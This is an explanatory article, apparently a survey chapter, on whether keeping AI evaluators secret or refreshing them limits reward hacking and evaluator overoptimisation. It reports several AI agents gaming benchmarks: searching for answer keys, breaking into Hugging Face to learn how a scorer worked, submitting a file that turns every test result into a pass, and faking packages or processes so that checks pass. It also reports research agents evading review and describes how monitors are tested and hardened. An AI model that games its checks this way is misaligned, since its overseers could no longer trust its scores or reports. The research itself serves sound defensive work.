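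These methods also protect against only one kind of error, a gap between the score on a hidden sample and the score that the same rule would give on unlimited data. If the rule itself is wrong, both scores are wrong. The sufficiency check, which rewarded padded explanations, would keep rewarding them no matter how many hidden cases a developer had or how much noise they added.

### Why popular benchmarks held up

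If reuse makes test sets unreliable this quickly, the most popular ones should have become useless. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were both heavily used for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran many existing classifiers on the new images.

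Every classifier was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model in the comparison dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, so chance could explain a difference of only about 1 point.

The falls look like overfitting, but the pattern across models suggests otherwise. Later classifiers had benefited from more years of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most. They actually lost less. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was approximately

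new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

in percentage points. A model that scored 93 on the old test would be expected to score about 84.5 on the new one, a loss of 8.5 points, while a model that scored 98 would lose only about 5. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11, and on both benchmarks the models' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost restore the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest images they had collected. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had reached the same conclusion from a first retest of CIFAR-10. A small bias shared equally by all models would be hard to detect by retesting, but the results are strong evidence against a bias that grew with years of reuse.

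In 2014, Dwork and colleagues wrote that Kaggle competitions frequently showed significant overfitting to the reused test set. But Blum and Hardt then examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and found little overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

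Weak search is a plausible explanation. The photo contest had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, or about nine per team, and computed its public score on 3,600 examples. If the labels had been yes-or-no answers, the majority-vote attack would have gained about 1 point with nine submissions and about 15 with all 1,785. The submissions together therefore provided enough feedback for a large gain, but no team used it that way.

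How people use the feedback probably matters as much as how much they receive. Blum and Hardt observe that someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect using the Ladder. Participants also build their models mainly from training data, and the best submissions in the photo contest tended to make the same mistakes as one another. Both facts leave much less room to fit the hidden labels than there would be if participants submitted random guesses and combined them by vote.

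A policy in training resembles the attacker more than the typical participant, because it receives a verdict on every output and training uses those verdicts to update its weights after each batch. So although the retests are good evidence that people can reuse a hidden benchmark to compare finished models, they are weak evidence that a hidden evaluator is safe to use as a reward.

### Held-out evaluators

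Kaggle also keeps part of each test set out of the feedback process. In the photo contest, the organizers left 8,400 examples out of the public leaderboard and used them only for the final ranking. A *held-out evaluator* of this kind gives the policy nothing to optimize against. The panel of frontier models in the rubric experiment had the same role.

A held-out evaluator can still accept a policy's errors if it shares blind spots with the training evaluator, as image classifiers often do with each other. It also stops being fully held out once developers use its results to make decisions. Suppose a flawed model has a 5 percent chance of passing a hidden check. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes has a 64 percent chance of getting a flawed one through within 20 attempts, even though no model was trained on the check. Using the check to choose the best of several saved versions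 of a model has a similar effect.

NIST recommends hidden checks in its advice on cheating in agent evaluations. On coding tasks, for example, evaluators can add hidden tests that use different values from the visible ones. A function that had stored the visible answers would fail these tests. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests improved detection only slightly in their experiment, so it also helps to review transcripts of what agents did, which is NIST's other main recommendation.

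Keeping answers secret also works only if agents can't find them elsewhere. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. NIST now runs its coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it allows agents to install software and visit a list of approved sites, since real security work often requires both.

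Developers can also limit the information given to the training evaluator. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not have access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This avoids rewarding the model directly for reasoning that looks good. A separate monitor can then check the reasoning as a held-out test, as long as its verdicts don't influence training.

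Secrecy can also give an agent a reason to look for the evaluator. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. A developer who relies on a hidden scorer therefore also needs access controls that keep the agent from finding it.

### When people have to guess the rule

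Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether an evaluator should publish its rule. Much of the debate concerns *strategic classification*, in which people change their behaviour or their records to get a better result from an algorithm. Loan applicants, for instance, may open extra credit cards to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures the effect of disclosure by dividing the designer's error when people know the rule and respond strategically by the error when the rule is secret and people report truthfully. This measure assumes that people who don't know the rule won't try to game it, so the ratio can't be less than 1 and secrecy always looks at least as good as disclosure.

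Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, made the opposite comparison. Their applicants try to work out the secret rule from other people's results. The *price of opacity* is

error when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule − error when they respond to the actual rule

A positive value means that the evaluator would do better to publish.

A small misunderstanding can cause a large error. For example, suppose a bank wants to approve everyone with a true score of at least 50, and anyone can easily raise their score by up to 10 points. The bank anticipates this and sets its threshold at 60. If it publishes the threshold, applicants with true scores from 50 to 60 raise their scores to 60 and get loans, while those below 50 can't reach it.

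Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants think it is 58. Those with scores between 50 and 58 raise them only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank turns all of them down, so a 2-point mistake leads to the rejection of every qualified applicant between 50 and 60. If applicants had guessed 62 instead, only those between 50 and 52 would lose out, because they would wrongly think they couldn't reach the threshold.

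Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. When each simulated applicant could learn from only a few other results, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each applicant could see 4,096 results, the reduction was still about 4 points. With very few results to learn from, the lender turned down about half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule. Secrecy therefore favoured applicants who knew many other borrowers.

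The price of opacity isn't always positive, because applicants' mistakes sometimes correct the lender's. It also depends on the lender raising its threshold as if everyone knew the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who knew how applicants would respond to their mistaken estimates could account for those responses when learning a rule. Much of the harm from secrecy comes from the lender no longer being able to predict how applicants will respond.

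*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator that updates its rule as people arrive one at a time. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the evaluator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by k, the largest number of different starting profiles that people can alter to look the same, depending on the situation.

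The second factor arises because publishing a rule also gives the evaluator information. In the standard model, someone who can see that no change would help leaves their profile alone, so the evaluator sees their true features. Someone guessing at a hidden rule may change their profile anyway, and the evaluator can't tell which of up to k original profiles the new one came from. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that hiding a rule usually multiplies errors by ten. They apply to evaluators that don't randomize, and they assume that some rule in the evaluator's set would make no mistakes once people responded to it.

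### The case for hiding what will be tested

Research in economics finds that secrecy can help when the evaluator hides which parts of a job it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared exam questions to police on the roads. Suppose police watch two of ten roads, and speeding on any road is worth $30 to a driver. If the police announce which two, drivers slow down only on those. If they keep it secret and the fine is $100, the expected fine on each road is $20, so drivers speed everywhere. Raising the fine to $200 makes the expected fine $40, so drivers obey the limit on all ten roads.

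Secrecy is therefore better when the chance of a check and the penalty are high enough to make drivers obey everywhere. When checks are rare or penalties weak, announcing their locations at least makes drivers obey there. Lazear likewise concluded that teachers should announce what they will test if students find learning very hard, but not if students learn easily.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, considered a worker with two tasks who knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the worker knows how much each task counts towards pay, they can concentrate on the more profitable one. Hiding the weights encourages the worker to split effort more evenly, to avoid neglecting the task that turns out to pay, but it also exposes them to more risk. Secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done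 together and the worker has only a weak preference between them and strongly dislikes risk.

That last condition makes the result hard to apply to AI. Training normally maximizes average reward, which makes the policy indifferent to risk. If the hidden weights on two tasks are equally likely to be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, such a policy should act as if each task had a weight of one half. It may then put most of its effort into the easier task. Lazear's argument doesn't require risk aversion, so choosing at random what to check could still work if the expected penalty is large enough.

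The studies reach different conclusions largely because they differ in what is hidden and in what people already know. Akyol and colleagues assume that secrecy stops gaming. Ghalme and colleagues and Shao and colleagues assume that people keep gaming with a mistaken or outdated idea of the rule. In the economic models, people know the possible checks and how likely each one is, but not which one will apply. A developer can create the same conditions by publishing what good work requires and drawing the test cases at random. The policy then has no hidden standard to guess, and it gains little from memorizing particular cases.

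Training also gives the agent much more feedback than lending does. A loan applicant may know a few other people's results, while a policy can receive verdicts on hundreds of thousands of its own outputs. This should make the policy less likely to fail because it has misunderstood the rule, but it also gives the policy far more opportunity to learn the rule's errors.

### What outsiders can no longer check

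Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to find out whether an evaluator works. The SWE-bench project publishes records of how agents reached their solutions. After users discovered that agents could look up fixes in a project's history, other people could use these records to assess the effect on the leaderboard. NIST also discovered from public records that other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which NIST had been allowing, so their scores were not directly comparable with its own. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which setting to use.

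With a private test, outsiders would have to trust the developer to find such problems. They can't tell whether a high score reflects good work or a gap in the tests, and a developer whose evaluator gives high scores has little reason to look for its flaws. NIST suggests publishing records for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. Where even that isn't possible, it recommends disclosing the evaluation's settings and the methods used to look for cheating. It also suggests that developers consider sharing model solutions only on request, since these help reviewers recognize shortcuts but would also help a model cheat.

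## Does refreshing the evaluator help?

Keeping an evaluator secret leaves its errors in place, while refreshing it can remove some of them. The developer replaces, retrains or patches the evaluator while the policy goes on improving, usually in one of three ways:

- retraining a learned evaluator on new judgements of the current policy's outputs
- patching a hand-written checker each time somebody finds an exploit
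- training the evaluator and the policy together, so that each adapts to the other

In the leap-year example, the developer could add 1900 to the test file, which would catch the divide-by-four function. But a function that treats 1900 as a special case would then pass every test and still get 1800 wrong. A patch is much more useful if it removes a whole class of errors rather than only the error that prompted it.

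### Why an incomplete proxy needs updating

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to refresh the evaluator. The paper models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The robot's objective counts only revenue and engagement. With an illustrative starting point, the outcome looks like this:

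| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Balanced | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss stops here because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, true value eventually drops below any given level. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and every optimization method that eventually pushes the proxy to its limit.

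The proof requires that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, and without them the result can fail. Suppose one attribute is worth 2 points per unit, another is worth 1, and their levels can't add up to more than 10. A robot that maximizes only the first attribute gains 2 points and loses 1 for every unit it shifts from the second to the first, so true value rises forever.

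Regular updates to the proxy can prevent the decline. At each update, the person compares the attributes by their *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of attribute i, U is true value and C is resource use, so sensitivity is roughly the value gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The new proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity.

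In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.167 for revenue and engagement and 0.078 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is a good choice. By the "later" stage, the sensitivities are 0.083 and 0.134, so the person should already have switched to a proxy that rewards diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates guarantee improvement until the attributes competing for a place in the proxy are equally sensitive. The guarantee has three conditions:

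- The robot lowers omitted attributes only when this helps to raise the ones in its objective.
- It changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
- It doesn't interfere with the person's ability to update its objective.

A robot that doesn't meet the first condition might do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The best way to guard against that worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

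The person also has to know how sensitive each omitted attribute is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, which would be a good reason to omit it. Updating therefore helps only if the developer has some independent information about the true objective, even if that information takes too many resources to use as a constant reward.

### Retraining a reward model on new answers

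Gao and colleagues kept their reward models fixed, but developers who train on human feedback often collect new comparisons and retrain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much this helps, using a policy with 410 million parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marks the better answer in each pair.
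3. The researchers train a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the comparisons.
4. They optimize the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for nearly every version of the experiment. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences in every version that restarted the policy from its original state. But the gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every version they tried.

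Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, the model had four times as much data as in the first, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. But the amount of data can't explain the whole improvement, because the fourth round was still much better than the first when Wolf and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 comparisons. Comparisons of the current policy's answers are evidently more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original policy's answers.

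Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds worked about as well as using the latest model alone. Combinations did better with the larger reward models. With those, taking the lowest score, the most cautious rule, gave results close to those from pooled data.

The policy that each round started from made a large difference. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves later training little to select from. Starting from a point between the original and latest policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most didn't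 recover.

Refreshing the evaluator therefore doesn't automatically repair a policy that has learned to exploit the old one. Restarting the policy does, but it also discards what the policy had learned properly, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far optimization can go.

They also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions grew further apart again at high KL divergences. Training the new reward model on the previous policy's answers corrected errors that policy had reached, but the new policy moved beyond those answers and could reach others.

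These are small models, and a gold model again stood in for human raters, whose mistakes new comparisons would repeat.

### When new labels repeat old errors

Retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from, and that reward model then shapes the next policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) deals with failures of this kind of training and cites research on "performative prediction", where using a model changes the data that developers later collect.

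For example, suppose a reward model overrates lists and the policy learns to format every answer as a list. Every new comparison is then between two lists. Even perfectly accurate raters could never choose prose over a list, so the new comparisons can't correct the error. Older comparisons still include both formats, which may be one reason pooling the data worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

The problem is worse if the old evaluator supplies the new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly retrained the final part of a reward model on labels derived from the original model's own scores. The improvement over leaving the reward model alone was "quite limited", which the paper attributes to the labels. For example, a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will label the longer answer as better, and training on that label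 will not correct the bias. A second method, which recalculated the scores using information from the current policy before each update, did consistently better.

If no outside information enters the loop, the evaluator's standard can drift. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model judged its own outputs during training. The judge accepted more and more outputs, while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Someone tracking only the acceptance rate would have seen steady progress. The paper argues that an audit needs tasks that played no part in development and a grader that doesn't share the development judge's systematic errors. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement it examined, only 60 percent reported results on tasks that the researchers had not used to select anything.

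### A Go program that lost again after retraining

The board game Go provides a long-running test of repeated repairs. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained to beat it. The most successful one exploited KataGo's handling of *cyclic* groups, or rings of connected stones.

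More computation didn't remove the weakness. The adversary could win even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. The weakness was therefore a general pattern that other programs shared.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. In February 2024, the developers added positions from two more adversaries. The researchers then trained one of their existing adversaries further against a later version of KataGo, and it won 56 percent of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

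That win rate was lower than the original attack had achieved against a version of KataGo without adversarial training, so the defence had some effect. The new attack also needed a larger and more oblong ring. The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes attacks more complicated and may narrow the range of attacks that work. But KataGo still lost more than half of its games to this opponent, which is a serious failure for a superhuman program.

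KataGo seems to have learned to handle the rings in its training data without learning a rule that covers rings in general. The attackers also had the advantage of starting from an adversary that already knew the basic strategy. Retraining was limited by the same problem in malware detection, where detectors trained on one kind of attack remained vulnerable to another. A developer who fixes one vulnerability at a time needs each fix to cover similar vulnerabilities too, and can only check whether it does by letting an attacker search again.

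The Go result, like the attacks on image classifiers, is better evidence of what a dedicated search for errors can find than of what ordinary training will find.

### Patching coded evaluators

A programmer can fix a hand-written checker directly, without relying on a network to generalize from examples. Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor, BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for ways to pass a benchmark without doing its tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

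On SWE-bench, an agent could submit a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically. The file changes every reported test result to a pass. Better isolation would prevent this tampering. Other flaws, such as scorers that only look for certain words, allowed gaming.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost none of the original exploits worked on the patched versions. But when they ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks.

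These four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of searching and patching, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each were still exploitable, and BenchJack found no working exploits for WebArena or OSWorld. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmarks that responded well to patching had features such as strong isolation between agent and evaluator and predictable scoring. Some of the others need a new design because they ran the agent and the evaluator in the same process, and a patch to the code couldn't separate them.

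A rate of zero means only that this auditor found nothing more. It ran every search, and a better attacker might succeed.

### Testing patches against stronger attackers

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used stronger models to test their patches. They first asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 computer-terminal tasks without seeing the checkers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

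Many of these tasks could be exploited in several unrelated ways. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The models passed the check by installing fake packages, by launching a fake process, and by replacing the program that lists the resolutions with one that prints the right answer. Blocking any one of these exploits would leave the other two available.

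Zhong and colleagues patched the checkers using three agents in a loop. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the checker to block any exploit the hacker finds, and a solver attempts the task honestly to make sure it can still be passed. The hacker can read the checker's code, and fixers working on different tasks share their patches. The hacker and the fixer both used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The researchers then tested the patched checkers against attacks by stronger models.

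The strongest results come from KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors. Before the patches, when the models had to find their own exploits, 76 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and 61 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's succeeded. When the researchers told Gemini about a published exploit, 62 percent of its attacks succeeded. All three rates fell to zero against the final checker.

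However, the researchers collected these attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the checker. The stronger models couldn't adapt to the patches, so this test resembles the ones that made many image defences look secure. The hacker was also still finding new exploits when the loop ended after 14 rounds on KernelBench.

A checker can still be exploitable after the hacker in the loop runs out of exploits. In a weaker version of the loop, the hacker couldn't read the checker's code and the fixers didn't share patches. The hacker ran out of exploits after two rounds, but 20 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks and 61 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's still passed.

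Terminal Bench has more varied tasks and was a more realistic test. Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 of its tasks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack each one three times without hints. Hardening cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 39.2 to 16.7 percent, and the share of tasks with at least one success from 55.8 to 30.3 percent. The success rate of exploits that people had already described fell less, from about 50 to 39 percent. These reductions are useful, but a training run makes far more than three attempts per task.

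The patches also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal Bench, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. On one debugging task, the fixer added a check that compares an intermediate calculation with a reference solution. The check blocked agents that had faked success but also rejected some honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

Some tasks can't have a reliable checker in their current setting. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

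### Repairs that undo one another

A new patch can reopen an old vulnerability or undo an earlier fix. Both happened on KernelBench. The loop there used only one reference solution to test whether the patched checker still accepted honest work. That solution didn't load custom code in the standard way, so the test didn't show the fixers that they had blocked the standard method. By the fifth round, the checker stopped nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks, but it also rejected every honest attempt.

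In the eleventh round, a fixer noticed the problem and narrowed the patch. The checker then accepted 94 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts while still stopping every attack. Over the next two rounds, the fixers imported shared patches from other tasks. These overwrote the repair, and the pass rate for honest attempts returned to zero.

The researchers later had the fixer relax the two patches that were too strict and applied the same change to the earlier versions. With this change, the final version had honest pass rates of 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and no attacks succeeded. But in the fifth-round version, the same change let through 61 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks, because a strict patch had been blocking attacks on holes that the fixers had not yet closed individually.

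Learned evaluators can forget in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains each new reward model only on the latest comparisons. The policy first exploits length, and the next reward model learns to penalize it. The policy then switches to lists, so the next comparisons contain no long answers. Nothing in those comparisons trains the newest reward model to penalize length, so the policy can return to its first exploit, and the evaluator would change every round without improving.

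Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility of such a cycle, but they found steady improvement in most versions. They ran only four rounds, though, which is few in which to see a cycle. The later Go attacks exploited the same general weakness again in a new form, which is closer to an incomplete repair than to a cycle.

Keeping a record of past failures is the obvious protection. A developer can train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, or test each new checker against every past exploit and honest solution. Both take more work as the record grows. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons, four rounds of training on the pooled data process 10,000 comparisons in total, counting repeats, compared with 4,000 if each reward model is trained on only the latest ones.

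### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

Training the evaluator and the agent together makes refreshing a regular part of the search, but the system may come to define "better" as whatever it already does. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues point out that a loop that changes its own criteria, with nothing fixed outside it, can in principle diverge.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to avoid this by tying the evaluator to a fixed set of correct answers. Their system takes its name from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It keeps an archive of programs, each containing agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate the results, and an agent that edits the code. The underlying language models don't change. The search runs in stages called epochs:

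1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and scores every task agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a set of examples with known verdicts, such as human grades for mathematical proofs.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different standards aren't comparable.

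The anchor score is a cautious estimate that accounts for the number of tests. An evaluator that judged 9 of 10 examples correctly would score about 64 percent, and one that judged 85 of 100 correctly would score about 78 percent. If every measured score is within 2 points of the true accuracy on the anchor, choosing the evaluator with the highest score can lower that accuracy by at most 4 points. This limits drift, at least on the kinds of example in the anchor.

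The system can also use old exploits to improve later evaluators. For paper writing, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer from a comparison system, which kept its evaluators fixed while improving its agents, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer accepted both at similar rates and still matched about 80 percent of the human verdicts.

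This method assumes that every AI-written paper in the collection deserves rejection. That may be reasonable while the papers are poor, but as the writer improves, the reviewer could learn to penalize signs of AI authorship instead of low quality. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer is harsh specifically on AI-generated text and that this reduced its accuracy.

The agents trained this way did better in several areas, though some results are stronger than others. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for the system with fixed evaluators. The reported percentages would all fit a test set of 28 tasks, and the gap would then be only two tasks. The new system also added a code reviewer to the benchmark's tests, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of refreshing an evaluator from the benefit of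 adding one.

In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the new system's papers and 21.8 percent of the fixed-evaluator system's. One of the four came from the new system itself. Without that reviewer, the rates were about 44 and 26 percent. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5 percent of the new system's papers and another 86 percent. No human reviewer read the papers, so it is hard to know how much better the new system's were.

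The gains in mathematical proofs are weaker. The new system's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator system and 4.07 for a hand-designed method. The margins of error are about 0.4 points. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, the agent's average was 4.03, slightly below the hand-designed method's 4.08. The agent also produced fewer proofs with full marks than the hand-designed method.

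The anchor is itself a fixed evaluator, and the search favours whatever scores well on it. An evaluator could learn to match the known verdicts using features that stop being reliable once agents produce new kinds of output. Iacob and colleagues keep a separate test set that the search never uses, which would reveal overfitting to the anchor's particular examples. That test set wouldn't reveal labelling errors that both sets share, or mistakes about outputs unlike those in either set.

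## How should secrecy and refreshing be weighed against each other?

A simple search model helps to compare the two remedies. Suppose one in every 10,000 candidates that a policy produces is an accepted error. The policy searches blindly, drawing each candidate at random and learning nothing from earlier verdicts. If p is the share of candidates that are accepted errors, the probability of finding at least one in n tries is

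1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 9.5 percent for 1,000 tries, 63 percent for 10,000 and over 99.9 percent for 100,000.

Secrecy can't lower these figures, because a blind search uses no information about the evaluator. Replacing the evaluator doesn't lower them either if the new one has different blind spots of the same total size. If a developer switched evaluators after every 1,000 tries, each try would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the probability of at least one success in 10,000 tries would still be 63 percent.

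Frequent replacement can even raise the risk when evaluators vary in quality. Suppose half of the evaluators a developer might build have no errors that the policy can reach, and the other half wrongly accept 2 candidates in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000. A developer who keeps one evaluator throughout has about a 50 percent chance of an accepted error in 100,000 tries. For a developer who switches to a new evaluator after every 1,000 tries, the chance is over 99.9 percent, because some of those evaluators will almost certainly be bad ones.

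### How refreshing limits reuse

Refreshing the evaluator helps once a policy has found an error that the evaluator accepts, because the policy can repeat that error. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs a day for 100 days and, after finding such an error, submits it every time until the evaluator changes.

| Evaluator replaced | Chance of at least one accepted error | Expected number of accepted errors |
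|---|---|---|
| Never | Over 99.9% | 90,000 |
| Every 10 days | Over 99.9% | 36,800 |
| Every day | Over 99.9% | 4,800 |
| After every output | Over 99.9% | 10 |

When the agent is unlikely to find the error within any one interval, the expected number is roughly Np(m + 1)/2, where N is the total number of outputs and m is the number between replacements. Halving the interval then roughly halves this number. A real policy would take time to shift towards the error, so these figures describe the worst case.

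The benefit of refreshing depends on the new evaluator rejecting what the old one wrongly accepted. Computer security has a similar technique called *moving target defence*, in which a system regularly changes some property that attackers rely on, such as where a program keeps its data in memory. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, model an attacker who studies a system, builds an attack and launches it. If the system changes before the attack takes effect, the attack fails. They argue that the benefit is often much smaller than people expect but can be significant when an attack takes a long time to develop.

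Refreshing a secret can add little protection against brute-force guessing. Evans and colleagues describe an attack on a web server that had to guess which of 65,536 possible memory layouts was in use and took about 216 seconds on average. Trying each layout in turn takes about 33,000 guesses on average. If the server changed its layout after every guess, the attacker could no longer rule out the layouts already tried, but the average would only double.

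Some attacks don't depend on the property that a refresh changes. Moving a program's data around in memory doesn't stop an attacker who exploits how a website handles database commands. Retraining a reward model on the same data with new random seeds has the same limitation, since the model's errors may come from the data.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) directly tested several defences that regularly change the malware detector, for example by cycling through configurations. They attacked these defences using transfer and repeated queries. In a later version of the study, they report evasion rates above 90 percent in some cases.

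Behavior learned from a flawed evaluator can persist after the evaluator is replaced, in a system's stored instructions as well as in a policy's weights. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a self-modifying coding system. A poisoned benchmark led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark. Anyone who refreshes an evaluator therefore also has to look for what the policy learned from the old one.

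### Searches that learn

In most training, though, the policy learns from the checker's verdicts as it searches, and secrecy can slow that learning. Suppose the policy's chance of finding an error starts at 1 in 10,000 per try and doubles after every 1,000 tries. It then has about a 96 percent chance of finding one within 5,000 tries, compared with 39 percent for a blind search.

Secrecy might slow the learning so that the chance doubles only every 2,000 tries, which would lower the probability to 63 percent. Replacing the evaluator every 2,000 tries, without secrecy, would lower it to 50 percent if each replacement made everything the policy had learned useless. With both measures, the policy would never improve on its starting rate, and the probability would be 39 percent. Secrecy therefore lets a developer refresh less often. But even together, the two measures can't bring the probability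 below that of a blind search. Going lower requires fewer tries, an evaluator with fewer errors, or a second check.

It is uncertain how much secrecy slows a capable agent. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which research agents told to evade review adapted to detailed feedback without changes to their weights. The feedback combined decisions, reasons and past attempts, so the study doesn't show how much the agents would have learned from the decisions alone.

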